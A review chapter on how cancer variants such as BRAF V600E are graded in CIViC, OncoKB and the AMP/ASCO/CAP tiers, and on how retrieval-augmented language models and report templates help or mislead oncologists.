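An evidence grade for a variant such as BRAF V600E means little without the cancer and the drug it applies to. In the trial that established vemurafenib for melanoma, about half of patients with the mutation responded to the drug. Doctors now usually combine a BRAF inhibitor with a drug that blocks MEK, the next protein in the same signalling chain. Dabrafenib plus trametinib is one such pair.

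In colorectal cancer, vemurafenib alone shrank the tumours of only one of 21 patients with V600E. Blocking BRAF in colorectal cancer cells removes a feedback signal that normally restrains the receptor EGFR, which then switches the growth pathway back on by another route. Melanoma cells usually have little EGFR, so they are less able to resist the drug this way.

The remedy was to block both BRAF and EGFR. In the randomised BEACON trial, 20% of previously treated patients with V600E colorectal cancer responded to the BRAF inhibitor encorafenib plus cetuximab, which blocks EGFR, compared with 2% on standard treatment. Median survival was 8.4 months, compared with 5.4 months on standard treatment.

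| | Melanoma | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Oncogenicity of V600E | Oncogenic | Oncogenic |
| AMP/ASCO/CAP | Tier I, Level A | Tier I, Level A |
| OncoKB | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Drugs behind the grade | BRAF inhibitor plus MEK inhibitor | BRAF inhibitor plus EGFR antibody |

A report that listed only "BRAF V600E, Tier I" would be correct for both patients but could still lead a doctor to the wrong drugs. The FDA accounted for this difference in 2022, when it approved dabrafenib plus trametinib for most advanced solid tumours with V600E but excluded colorectal cancer.

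The example is also a reason for caution about evidence from other tumours, which researchers often count as actionable. *Molecular profile of residual triple-negative breast cancer*, for example, counts Tier II, Level C, and the Portuguese study that applied ESCAT counts Tier III. By that standard, V600E in colorectal cancer was actionable with vemurafenib as soon as the drug worked in melanoma, but only one of 21 patients with colorectal cancer responded.

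### One CIViC record, field by field

The basic unit of CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer) is the evidence item, a structured statement from one source. According to CIViC's *Curating Evidence*, the source must be a peer-reviewed paper indexed in PubMed or an abstract from an ASCO or American Society of Hematology meeting. One paper can supply several items.

Quidwai, Thibaud and colleagues (2026), in *OncoCITE*, examined an item about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow:

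| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | KRAS G12A | The change in the gene |
| Disease | Multiple myeloma | The cancer that the statement covers |
| Evidence type | Predictive | The statement concerns response to treatment |
| Drug | Melphalan | A chemotherapy drug |
| Significance | Resistance | The variant makes the drug less effective |
| Direction | Supports | The source backs the statement |
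| Source | A 2002 paper | The study that a reader can check |

The item also has an evidence level: A for validated associations, B for clinical studies, C for case reports, D for laboratory work and E for indirect inference. An experiment on myeloma cells is therefore Level D. Curators separately rate their confidence in the evidence from one to five stars.

Significance and direction are easy to confuse. In the colorectal trial, one of 21 patients responded to vemurafenib. A curator would record this result with the significance "sensitivity" and the direction "does not support". This means the trial did not show that V600E makes these tumours sensitive, which is a weaker finding than support for resistance.

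Anyone with an account can submit an item, which an editor then accepts or rejects. Users can later propose revisions, which editors also review. *CIViCdb 2022* explains that curators can then combine the items on one variant, disease and therapy into an "assertion", an overall judgement that applies the AMP/ASCO/CAP tiers or the oncogenicity rules. Because an item records only what one study found, a clinician who reads it as the state of knowledge could easily be misled.

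The KRAS item had passed review, but it was wrong. Quidwai and colleagues checked the 2002 paper and found that it reported experiments on two other drugs, dexamethasone and doxorubicin. It mentioned melphalan only in the introduction, in a sentence about a paper from 2000. The claim about resistance may still be true, but CIViC also has items from the 2000 paper, so a reader counting sources could think that two studies had tested melphalan when only one had.

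### OncoKB's curation and its FDA recognition

Staff scientists and clinicians write and review OncoKB's entries, and the public can only send feedback. CIViC keeps individual studies side by side, including those that contradict each other, while OncoKB gives users one current level for each match. This makes OncoKB quicker to use in a clinic and CIViC better for checking why a match has its level. Anyone can reuse CIViC's data, but hospitals need a licence to use OncoKB in patient reports. Companies have also begun to connect these databases to language models. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reported an example involving OncoKB in September 2026.

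In October 2021 the FDA recognised part of OncoKB as a source of valid scientific evidence, the first time it had done so for a database of tumour variants. Developers of tumour sequencing tests can cite the recognised entries when they apply to the FDA, instead of assembling the same evidence again.

The FDA's recognition of OncoKB covers links between variants and cancers at two of the agency's three levels, mutations with evidence of clinical significance and mutations with potential clinical significance. It excludes the top level, companion diagnostics, which are tests approved by the FDA for use with a particular drug. Test makers must still validate their tests. OncoKB marks the recognised content separately from the rest. The label "FDA-recognised" does not on its own show that the FDA has reviewed a given drug match, and it is not an endorsement of a treatment for an individual patient.

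### What 11,312 CIViC items reveal

Quidwai and colleagues built OncoCITE, a system of language-model agents that reads papers and drafts evidence items. To show why it was needed, they analysed all 11,312 items in CIViC, which came from 3,083 publications.

Among the predictive items in CIViC, 39.2% are at Level D, meaning laboratory work, and only 5.8% are at Level A. An entry in CIViC is therefore not by itself a reason to treat. The star ratings do little to distinguish the levels, because their median is about three at each one.

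Coverage is also uneven. About 2,800 items, a quarter of the database, concern von Hippel–Lindau disease, a rare inherited disorder that causes tumours. Other rare cancers have few entries. This probably reflects curators' choice of subjects more than the amount of evidence.

The median delay in curation was 31 days, but the slowest tenth of items took more than 21 months. The researchers estimated that papers on emerging drug targets take two to three years after publication to enter a database. A clinician who checks a variant in a fast-moving area may therefore see evidence that predates the newest drugs.

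The researchers also found 238 combinations with conflicting evidence. Conflicts can arise without any error, since two small studies of the same drug can reach different results by chance or because their patients differed. But someone who stops at the first matching item may get the opposite answer from someone who reads them all.

Resistance accounts for 35% of predictive items and sensitivity for 64%. Quidwai and colleagues call resistance underrepresented, but they don't say what its share should be, and researchers may publish more about drugs that work. Their test on myeloma gives better evidence of a gap. OncoCITE found two more resistance mutations in a paper from which CIViC's curators had recorded one item. One is in the gene PSMG2 and is linked to bortezomib resistance, and the other is in NR3C1 and is linked to resistance to dexamethasone, which is also a standard myeloma drug.

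That test used the ten myeloma papers in CIViC, published between 2000 and 2015. The researchers compared the 33 existing items with the papers and judged eight (24.2%) wrong. All eight came from two papers. Four were the melphalan items, which covered four KRAS mutations. The other four came from a study that counted RAS mutations and found them in 5% of patients with an early, often harmless condition and 31% of patients with myeloma. CIViC listed this study as evidence of resistance to melphalan, although it tested no drugs.

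The 24.2% error rate is a rough guide at best. The errors within each paper share one cause, so this is closer to two mistakes in ten papers than eight in 33, and the papers are old and cover a single disease. The researchers' correction is also debatable, because they reclassified the mutation count as prognostic, but a difference in frequency between two groups doesn't show what course any patient's disease will take.

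OncoCITE recovered 21 of the 25 items that remained after excluding the eight wrong ones. It also proposed 45 distinct new items, and the team judged 44 of them valid. If that judgement is right, CIViC's curators had recorded fewer than half of the usable findings in papers they had already read. An outside group would need to confirm the figure because the team was checking its own software.

### Disagreement between databases and laboratories

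Quidwai and colleagues compared five databases and found that no two graded evidence in the same way. They counted more than 3,200 variants in 470 genes in CIViC and more than 5,000 in 680 genes in OncoKB. Databases that agree on the facts may still label them differently. If a drug is approved for a variant in one cancer and the patient has a different cancer, the match is Tier II, Level C on the AMP/ASCO/CAP scale, Level 3B in OncoKB and Tier III on ESCAT. CIViC may have a Level A item for the first cancer and nothing for the patient's.

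Before 2017, laboratories had no common scale. *Clinically actionable cancer somatic variants (CACSV)* cites a survey of more than 44 laboratories, in which 40% used five tiers, 30% used three and the rest used something else. When AMP later tested how well the joint guideline had worked, 86% of participants correctly separated clinically significant variants from uncertain and benign ones (AMP, 2022). In the accompanying survey, 71% of respondents had adopted the guideline, and more than 90% of those used its tiers in their reports. Roughly a third of respondents were therefore still not using its tiers five years after publication.

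The 86% agreement is also for the easier distinction. It doesn't measure how often laboratories agreed on Level C or Level D, which could decide whether a patient hears about a trial. *Next-generation sequencing reporting practices among the Genomics Organization for Academic Laboratories*, a survey of academic laboratories published in July 2026, found that reporting criteria and formats still vary greatly. AMP and CAP have separately recommended a clearer layout for the reports.

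AMP concluded that laboratories needed a finer classification and more detailed instructions, and it is revising the guideline. It invited comments on draft recommendations until 28 February 2025. The draft relied mainly on a literature search that ended in November 2022, which the working group planned to update (AMP, *Open Public Comment*). AMP's meeting in November 2025 included a session on the revision, which Guideline Central (2025) still described as an "upcoming guideline". At the end of April 2026, AMP's *Practice Guidelines* page listed the 2017 version and no successor.

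According to the Association for Pathology Informatics' *API's Response to the Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation and Reporting* (2025), the draft guidelines would add a Level E for variants that laboratories judge oncogenic but that lack definite clinical evidence. The actionability scale would then include the result of the oncogenicity rules. The association warned that doctors could misread the new level unless AMP supplied precise definitions and examples.

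The draft also extended the tiers to tumour DNA in the blood, which is harder to interpret because ageing blood cells can acquire mutations of their own and release them into the same sample. It proposed tiers for composite biomarkers such as MSI, which combine many DNA changes into one result. The association welcomed this proposal but warned that laboratories calculate these biomarkers differently.

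### Why a new biomarker has no entry

GPRC5D is a protein on myeloma cells and the target of talquetamab, a drug the FDA approved in 2023. A paper published that year described eight alterations of the GPRC5D gene in connection with resistance to the drug. When Quidwai and colleagues analysed CIViC, it had no items on the gene. If a patient's myeloma had returned during treatment and sequencing had shown one of these alterations, a search of CIViC would have found nothing, even though relevant evidence existed.

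GPRC5D came from a set of five recent myeloma papers, which yielded 39 items that CIViC lacked. The papers were selected from those CIViC did not yet cover, so the result illustrates a gap but does not show how common gaps are.

Candidates from explainability studies are harder to grade because a SHAP ranking supports a claim about a model, and none of these scales has a grade for that. The platelet gene SLC38A2, which ranked near the top in the cancer detection study by Hajjar and colleagues, would need published evidence linking it to a patient's diagnosis, outlook or treatment. MDM4 has more support because P-NET's developers tested it in prostate cancer cells. Those experiments would count as Level D in CIViC and support at most Tier II, Level D on the AMP/ASCO/CAP scale.

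Some candidates also don't fit the databases' structure. CIViC developed around changes in single genes, and OncoKB's entries mostly describe DNA alterations. Curators have no variant to which they can attach one of COMPASS's immune concepts or a score that a model computes from a tissue slide.

A missing entry is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Perhaps nobody has studied the variant, curators haven't reached an existing study, or researchers found no effect and never published the result. A clinician shouldn't conclude that the variant is harmless, that a drug can't work, or that the variant is promising because it is novel.

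The variant may still fall under a broader entry. In its March 2026 release, OncoKB replaced some lists of individual mutations with rules that cover every oncogenic or likely oncogenic variant within a defined part of the protein. A rare mutation that meets these criteria can now match a treatment without its own entry. The clinician can also search recent papers and open trials. The PIK3CA experts recommend taking questions of significance and treatment priority to a molecular tumour board, a meeting of specialists who decide how genomic findings should affect treatment.

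A variant's evidence level can also change after the laboratory has sent its report. *Consensus Recommendations to Optimize Testing for New Targetable Alterations*, which covers lung cancer, advises laboratories to list Tier III variants because later evidence may make them actionable. It also recommends that they re-examine old reports when an oncologist asks, and consider issuing a revised report if a grade has changed. A laboratory that found ERBB2 amplification in a small bowel cancer in early March 2026 would have reported it at OncoKB Level 3A. By April the same result was Level 2, but an oncologist using the original report would still have seen Level 3A.

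## Linking language model answers to curated evidence

To check a variant in CIViC, a clinician has to find the database's name for it, read a record for each study and reconcile any that conflict. A language model can summarise these records in plain English in seconds. But if it answers only from its training data, it often misses evidence or invents details. Developers therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents or database records for each question and the model answers from them, usually with citations.

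### From a question to a cited answer

Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues (2026), in *CIViC MCP*, describe a public server that connects language models to CIViC. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for a model to use outside tools. One example question asks what the mutation Y646F in the gene EZH2 means in follicular lymphoma, a blood cancer. The system answers it in five steps, and a careful user adds a sixth:

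1. The model picks out the variant and the disease, and the drug if the question names one.
2. The model chooses a tool. One fetches evidence items and the other fetches assertions.
3. The server matches each name to CIViC's preferred label.
4. The server sends CIViC a query that the developers wrote in advance. It returns the matching records with their evidence levels, links and a definition of each field.
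5. The model writes an answer from those records and links to them.
6. The user checks each claim against its source.

The matching step is harder than it looks, because one mutation can have several names. Many papers call EZH2 Y646F "Y641F" because they number the protein differently. The server compares the user's wording with lists of known aliases and picks the closest one using Dice's coefficient, which counts the pairs of neighbouring characters that two names share:

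Dice = 2 × shared pairs / (pairs in first name + pairs in second name)

Comparing names by spelling alone can rank a different mutation above a synonym. The KRAS mutation G12C, which has approved drugs in lung cancer, has the character pairs G1, 12 and 2C. G12D, a different mutation that those drugs don't target, has the pairs G1, 12 and 2D. The two names share two pairs, so they score 4/6, or 0.67. "Gly12Cys" is another way of writing G12C, but it has seven pairs and shares only two with G12C, so it scores 4/10, or 0.40. The alias lists correct this ranking for the names they contain.

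*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) presents CIViC-Fact, a benchmark and program for checking CIViC's entries against the papers they cite. The program splits a paper into passages of 1,000 characters, ranks them by relevance to the claim and gives the top five to a language model, which labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The program needs the full paper because 61% of CIViC's clinically relevant claims depend on results that do not appear in the abstract.

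### Searching papers or querying records

Many RAG systems search documents, including one that Berman, Malek and colleagues (2025) built for the molecular tumour board at a hospital in Tübingen and described in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*. Their software turned PubMed articles into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. It then fetched the articles whose numbers were closest to those of a short query, such as a cancer type plus a gene. They kept the queries short because longer ones brought back too much irrelevant material.

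This kind of search finds articles on the right subject, but they may not bear on the patient's treatment. Board members judged 87% of the cited articles irrelevant to the case when software wrote the queries, and 68% when a clinician wrote them.

The CIViC server instead looks up named fields. It returns the records for a given variant, filtered by disease and drug if the user specifies them, and it reads the live database, so its data don't go out of date. The developers first let the model, Claude Sonnet 4, write its own queries, but it often got the field names wrong, and the queries failed or returned too much. The server now uses queries written in advance, which are more reliable but can answer only the kinds of question the developers foresaw.

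Structured data also helps when the software retrieves from a stored copy. *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, a preprint from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, tested a model on 234 drug-biomarker pairs. Accuracy was 73% to 85% with an unstructured database and 91% to 99% with a structured one. Precision, the share of recommendations that were correct, rose from 49% to 80%.

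Live database queries work particularly well for questions about numbers. *Query Augmented Generation (QAG) from the Genomic Data Commons* found that language models answering from memory underestimated mutation frequencies compared with the figures in a large public cancer database.

### How much retrieval improves accuracy

The earliest tests gave models no database. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology*, four models suggested treatment options for ten fictional patients that differed substantially from the experts' choices. Lammert, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) then built a retrieval system and tested it on ten fictional cases in *Expert-Guided Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support in Precision Oncology*. Its suggestions agreed with the experts' 94.7% of the time, but the team had improved the system on those same cases with feedback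 from the tumour board, so this was not an independent test.

Later studies compared the same model with and without retrieval. In *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*, the final version of the Dana-Farber study, Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) linked a model to the Molecular Oncology Almanac (MOAlmanac), a curated database of targeted drugs and their biomarkers. Dougherty gives the results for the model alone in *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant*. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* describes an agent, a model that chooses its own tools, with access to OncoKB, PubMed and Google. In *Benchmarking large language models GPT-4o, llama 3.1, and qwen 2.5*, Lin, Kao and colleagues tested three models on classifying variants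 and added retrieval to one of them.

| Study | Model | Task | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | GPT-4o | Recommend approved drugs for invented cases | 86% to 89% | Up to 95% |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | GPT-5 | Report which claims CIViC supports | 30% | 95% |
| *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* | GPT-4 | Make decisions on 20 realistic patient cases | 30% | 87% |
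| Lin and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | Separate clinically relevant variants from uncertain ones | 57% | 66% |

The gains vary so much partly because the tasks differ. In the CIViC test, the model received 100 combinations of a variant, a cancer and a drug, and had to report which claims the database supports. GPT-5 on its own could only guess what the curators had recorded, and it missed 65 of 108 supported claims, usually by answering "no evidence". A version of GPT-5 that browsed the web like a person reached 83%, but took about 425 seconds per question instead of 43.

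CIViC also supplied the answer key, so the test measures how well a system reproduces the database. A model that repeated the mistaken record about KRAS and melphalan, described earlier, would be scored as correct.

The Dana-Farber test is closer to clinical work because its roughly 100 questions came from oncologists at Boston-area hospitals. The linked model answered 93% correctly, though with so few questions the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The preprint had put the accuracy of the model alone at 54% to 69%, well below the later 86% to 89%. The benefit of adding a database therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers prompt the model and score its answers. Dougherty describes the tool as suitable for research only.

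The study by Lin and colleagues is now mostly useful as a record of older models. GPT-4o was right on 73% of 10,506 variants from 612 patients' reports, and Llama 3.1 on about 50%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o identified 94% of the uncertain variants but missed nearly half of the clinically relevant ones. A more detailed prompt raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy to 72%, a larger gain than retrieval gave, but made the model less accurate at assigning evidence levels.

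Assigning evidence levels was much harder for all three models. They matched OncoKB's level for about a third of variants and CIViC's for 12% to 25%, and they tended to grade variants too highly. When a variant had an OncoKB resistance level, they often gave it a treatment level instead, which could lead a doctor to choose a drug that is likely to fail.

Without retrieval, newer models do somewhat better than older ones. *Large language models for tumor genomic interpretation* (Yu, Darmofal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models separate cancer-driving variants from harmless ones, using 13,470 variants and OncoKB as the reference. On F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of true cases found, GPT-4o scored 0.75, GPT-5 0.80 and AlphaMissense, a specialised predictor, 0.90.

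### Drugs that the evidence warns against

*From Mutation to Medication* (Ashrafi and Daneshjou, November 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, on drug resistance. Each case named a cancer, a variant and a proposed drug, and the model had to answer "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" or "do not recommend". The researchers counted the first two answers as endorsements. The main set had 312 cases in which CIViC records resistance to the drug and 418 in which it records sensitivity.

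| Model | Endorsed the drug despite recorded resistance | Endorsed the drug when CIViC records sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 82% |

Readers need the second column to interpret the first. Qwen endorsed nearly everything, so there is no sign that the variant affected its answers. Claude Opus 5 separated the two groups best, with GPT-5 close behind, but GPT-5 still strongly recommended the drug in 12% of resistance cases.

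The researchers then added the relevant CIViC statement to the prompt to simulate perfect retrieval. Across the seven models compared, strong recommendations fell to between 0.3% and 3.5% of resistance cases. Endorsements of any kind fell less far, to between 6% and 23%, and most of the remaining ones were "consider". That can be a defensible answer when a variant has only weak evidence of resistance, for example within a clinical trial.

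These error rates depend on which database is the reference. OncoKB included assessments of 175 of the 312 resistance cases, and only 41 of those assessments indicated resistance. On those 41 cases, four models from three companies endorsed the drug at most 2.4% of the time. Many of the apparent failures therefore involve variants on which curators disagree, and a system built on one database will reflect its curators' judgements. No clinicians answered the cases, so it is also unclear how often an oncologist would have disagreed with CIViC.

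### How a cited answer can still be wrong

The system may match the wrong variant. Lin and colleagues give the example of NTRK1 Q570*, a mutation that cuts the NTRK1 protein short. Drugs that block NTRK1 work in tumours where the gene has fused with another, but there is no evidence that Q570* activates the protein. Llama 3.1 still graded the variant at CIViC's Level A, and GPT-4o graded it at Level B.

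Retrieving the wrong record can be worse than retrieving none. Ashrafi and Daneshjou replaced the correct resistance statement with one about a different, drug-sensitive variant of the same gene. Claude Haiku 4.5's endorsement rate was 45% with no statement, 18% with the correct statement and 53% with the wrong one. A system can catch most of these errors by showing the user's wording next to the database's label and asking for confirmation unless the gene, position and amino acid change all match exactly.

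A record can also be out of date. The EZH2 answer described earlier presents the mutation as a sign of sensitivity to tazemetostat, which has since been withdrawn from the market. A live query doesn't prevent this, because the record describes a study and the study's result has not changed. Records can also predate a change in the database's format. CIViC's curators have been able to record combinations of variants only since January 2023, and they entered more than 85% of the database before then. Reisle and colleagues found 66 faulty entries in one review, and 17 of them should have listed a combination.

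To catch outdated records, software can show each record's last revision date and compare every drug with a current list of approvals. The list must cover the patient's country, and the Dana-Farber tool lets users choose between the United States and the European Union. MOAlmanac's experts update it monthly or quarterly, so an approval from last week may be missing.

A citation may be invented, or it may be real but fail to support the sentence. Berman and colleagues sorted the references in 40 answers from Llama 2, a small model by current standards:

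| Type of reference | Share |
|---|---|
| On PubMed as cited | 76% |
| On PubMed, but with a slightly wrong title | 3% |
| Real, but not on PubMed | 3% |
| Invented | 17% |

One answer explained resistance to drugs that target HER2 by citing a real 1999 study, but that study described the crystal structure of a complex containing the protein RhoA. Newer models also make citation errors. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with PubMed and found only 49% fully correct. It did not check whether the references supported the advice.

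*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates the questions of whether a reference exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Software can settle the first question by copying PubMed IDs directly from the retrieved records, so that the model never writes a reference.

Software is only partly reliable at judging whether a source supports a claim. The best checker in the CIViC-Fact study, a small open model trained for the task, was 89% accurate when experts picked the passages and 85% when software did. GPT-4.1, which wasn't trained for the task, was 74% accurate. Experts agreed with each other 78% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether a paper gave enough information. The checkers' written explanations also need checking, since 14% of GPT-4.1's contained major errors. In one, the model wrote that a study had tested ibuprofen when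 it hadn't.

An automated checker is still useful for deciding which entries people should review first. Reisle and colleagues estimate that reviewing the 16% of CIViC entries that their program flags would catch 57% of the errors. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from a random sample of 90 entries with only seven errors, four of them in flagged entries.

Evidence from another cancer is harder to deal with, because doctors sometimes want it. The Tübingen board prefers studies of the patient's own tumour type but also considers drugs that worked against the same alteration in other cancers. A language model could cite a real melanoma trial of vemurafenib for a patient with BRAF-mutated colorectal cancer, but the drug alone rarely works in colorectal cancer. Software can compare the disease in each record with the patient's diagnosis, then keep the citation and label it "same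 cancer" or "different cancer".

*OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and its smaller version for this sort of error in 500 invented lung cancer cases. Some cases proposed a drug that had support only in another cancer. The models approved unsupported drugs at most 2.2% of the time. They did much worse on 60 cases where the drug suited the mutation but the patient was frail or had already had many treatments. The correct label for these cases was "partially supported", and the models missed it at least 83% of the time. Adding five CIViC records to the prompt raised the miss rate to 100%, which is unsurprising because CIViC records have no information about the patient's fitness.

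A rule-based program by the same team missed only 6.7% of the 60 cases. The program had an advantage because the team wrote both its rules and the definitions behind the cases, but the result suggests that fixed rules work well for facts such as the patient's fitness score.

An empty search result can lead to two opposite errors. One is inventing an answer, as the Dana-Farber model sometimes did when a patient had no approved option. After the researchers adjusted it to be less creative, it reported that there was none. The other is reading a missing record as a negative finding, which would be wrong for the GPRC5D alterations in myeloma.

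The CIViC benchmark can't show how a system handles missing records, because every combination in it came from an existing record. Developers would need to test variants they know are missing. The search program, rather than the model, should also report the outcome of each search. Its message should give the databases searched, the date and the number of records found, and distinguish among a name it couldn't match, a search that found nothing, and studies that found no effect.

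### Justifying an answer and explaining the model

If a system avoids all these errors and every citation is real, current and relevant, the citations justify the answer because a reader can check that the evidence supports it. They don't show how the model reached the answer, so they can support a biological or treatment claim but not a claim about how the model works.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates the difference with a model that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document. If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is faithful. If the model already had the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, the citation is correct but not faithful. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases. Developers don't always measure faithfulness. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*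 (2026) names three AI search agents whose papers report answer quality but not how many citations are faithful.

As with gene rankings, one way to test faithfulness is to change the input and rerun the model. The experiment in which Ashrafi and Daneshjou swapped CIViC statements did this for two of the models in the earlier table:

| Statement in the prompt | GPT-4o endorsed the drug | Gemini 2.5 Flash endorsed the drug |
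|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 30% |
| Sensitivity of another variant of the gene | 45% | 5% |
| Resistance of the patient's variant | 18% | 6% |

GPT-4o's answers depended on what the statement contained. Gemini became much more cautious with either statement, even the one reporting that the drug works. If Gemini declined to recommend a drug and cited the resistance record, the citation would be correct, but the record's content would probably not be why it declined.

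Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model whether the variant causes resistance to the drug. GPT-4o endorsed the drug in 60.5% of the cases where it had said the variant causes resistance. When they quoted that answer back to it, the rate fell to 0.9%. When they falsely told it that it had concluded the opposite, the rate rose to 95.2%. Claude Opus 5's rate rose only from 10% to 18% with the false statement. GPT-4o's recommendation evidently depended less on its stated view of the variant than on whichever conclusion appeared in the prompt.

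When one model describes another, fluent text can make it even harder to tell justification from explanation. In *XAI in Genomics with LLM Generated Explanations in Oncology*, Bichindaritz, Saleem and Kotula gave a Gemini chatbot the data of two breast cancer patients whom a survival model had matched as similar. The chatbot produced several pages about shared pathways, along with summaries for an oncologist and for a patient. It had only the patients' data and its general knowledge, not the survival model's calculations, so its account may be biologically sound but can't be evidence of why the model matched the patients. The researchers present the system as a prototype and call for much more thorough checks before clinical use.

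For a clinician choosing a drug for one patient, a checked citation is often enough explanation. If a system recommends encorafenib plus cetuximab for colorectal cancer with BRAF V600E and links to the BEACON trial, the trial is the reason to use the drugs. That reason would hold even if the model had guessed, so the clinician has little need to know how the model produced its answer. This works when the question is narrow, the source covers the same variant, cancer and drug, and someone reads the source.

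Linking answers to curated evidence works less well when the answer depends on facts about the patient that the system never received. For one Tübingen patient with extra copies of ERBB2, the board chose trastuzumab deruxtecan because of a strong HER2 stain and because the patient had already received trastuzumab. The query included neither fact, so a sound citation for another HER2 drug could still lead to the wrong choice.

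Citations also cover only the options in the answer. If a system lists two drugs and omits a third, a clinician can't tell from the references whether the software failed to retrieve the third drug's record, the model overlooked it, or the evidence was too weak. A log of every record the search returned would at least show whether the model received that drug's record.

The gap is widest when another model supplies the variant. The GPT-4 agent in the accuracy comparison can use software that predicts BRAF mutations from a tissue slide, then look up drugs in OncoKB. If the software has detected microsatellite instability instead of a BRAF mutation, the OncoKB citation will be accurate for a mutation the patient doesn't have. The clinician would need a sequencing result to confirm the mutation, and whoever approves the system would need to know what the slide model relies on.

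## What clinicians ask for and what changes their decisions

An oncologist usually has a few minutes to consider a model's output for one patient. Researchers have studied what clinicians want from an explanation, whether they understand it, whether it makes them more willing to accept the model's advice, and whether it improves their decisions. The answers often differ, because clinicians ask for explanations they then cannot use and like some that do not change their decisions.

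### What oncologists say they want

In a survey of 204 US oncologists, 84.8% said that oncologists should be able to explain the AI models behind clinical decisions, but that patients did not need an explanation, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Harvard Medical School researchers ran the survey between November 2022 and July 2023. Being able to explain a model is a demanding standard, because a doctor can read a chart of gene scores without being able to explain what it means.

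The oncologists were less sure what to do when a model recommended a different treatment from their own. The most common answer, from 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. This is hard to reconcile with the view that patients need no explanation, since the patient would have the doctor's reasons for one option and only a model's output for the other.

Requests look different when researchers ask about daily work rather than AI in principle. Zheng, Feng and colleagues, in *Need Analysis of Clinician-Oriented Integrated Precision Oncology Decision Support Tools*, observed discussions of 143 patients at Peking University Cancer Hospital, then interviewed 17 staff who treat cancer or interpret genetic tests. They counted how many interviewees raised each need:

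| Need | Interviewees who raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that helps with choosing a therapy | 17 |
| Up-to-date information on clinical trials | 14 |
| Changes to guidelines and new conference results | 12 |
| Searching by gene function, pathway or patient characteristics | 10 |
| Whether a suitable trial is open and within the patient's reach | 9 |
| Automatic summaries of a patient's records | 8 |
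| Prediction models | 4 |

The counts show how many people mentioned each need, not how much it mattered to them, but the reasons people gave were concrete. One surgeon described checking patients against printed lists of trial criteria, item by item. Those who wanted prediction models hoped to learn whether an expensive test or a painful biopsy was worth ordering, or how risky an operation would be. Nobody mentioned needing an explanation of how a model reaches its output, but the subject may not have come up, because the interviews were mainly about genetic test reports and databases.

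*Assessing Quality Gaps and Clinician Perspectives on AI Integration* (Thanabalachandran, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 oncologists and pathologists at 14 Ontario hospitals about sequencing for colorectal cancer. They wanted reports that put actionable findings first, grade the alterations clearly and link each result to a therapy. Long reports and results scattered over several addenda made important findings easy to miss. Most of the oncologists were comfortable interpreting common results but wanted help from a pathologist or tumour board with rarer ones.

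The participants' most serious complaint was that sequencing results often had not arrived by the first oncology appointment, so doctors had to start treatment without them or make the patient wait. Explaining a biomarker would not fix that delay. They suggested using AI to find patients who should have a test and to flag overdue results, but they also raised concerns about accuracy, privacy and accountability. Only 22 of the 59 people invited took part, and most worked at academic hospitals, so the group may have been unusually interested in the subject.

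### A report template built for oncologists

The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Molecular Biomarker Report* (2025) is a template for the kind of report that the Ontario doctors described. *Developing Consensus for a More Provider-Friendly Next-Generation Sequencing Molecular Biomarker Report* (Gibson, El Achi and Altenburger, 2025) explains how the association and the College of American Pathologists developed it. A working group reviewed 17 lung cancer sequencing reports from public, private and academic laboratories, comparing their length, use of colour, formatting, order of information, and what each included or omitted. The group then combined this review with published research, public comments and its members' experience.

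After the patient's details and tumour type, the template begins with a table of results. For an invented patient with colorectal cancer, the first row might be:

| Tier | Variant detected | Alteration type | Allele frequency | Level of evidence | Targeted therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | BRAF V600E | Missense | 28% | Therapeutic, Level A | Encorafenib plus cetuximab |

Allele frequency is the share of DNA copies read at a position that carry the variant. The row takes a few seconds to read and names the drugs for this patient's cancer, so a reader is less likely to choose the drugs that work in melanoma. A second short table gives broader results such as microsatellite instability (MSI).

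The reasoning comes later, in a section on each variant. That section has separate headings for the variant's implications for treatment and for prognosis, and it separates evidence in the patient's own tumour type from evidence in others. Each report must also state prominently that the findings reflect one point in time and may change. The report then lists variants of unknown significance, followed by the limits of the test.

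Some of the template's omissions may cause trouble. Laboratories may leave out protein stain results unless they are directly relevant, or refer the reader elsewhere for them. The Tübingen tumour board chose a HER2 drug partly because of a strong protein stain, so an oncologist with a similar patient would need both the report and the document with the stain results. The section on clinical trials is optional, although 14 of the 17 interviewees in Beijing wanted trial information. The template also has no field for a model's prediction or an explanation of it. A laboratory that inferred a biomarker from a tissue slide would have to describe the model under the test's methods and limitations, several pages after the result.

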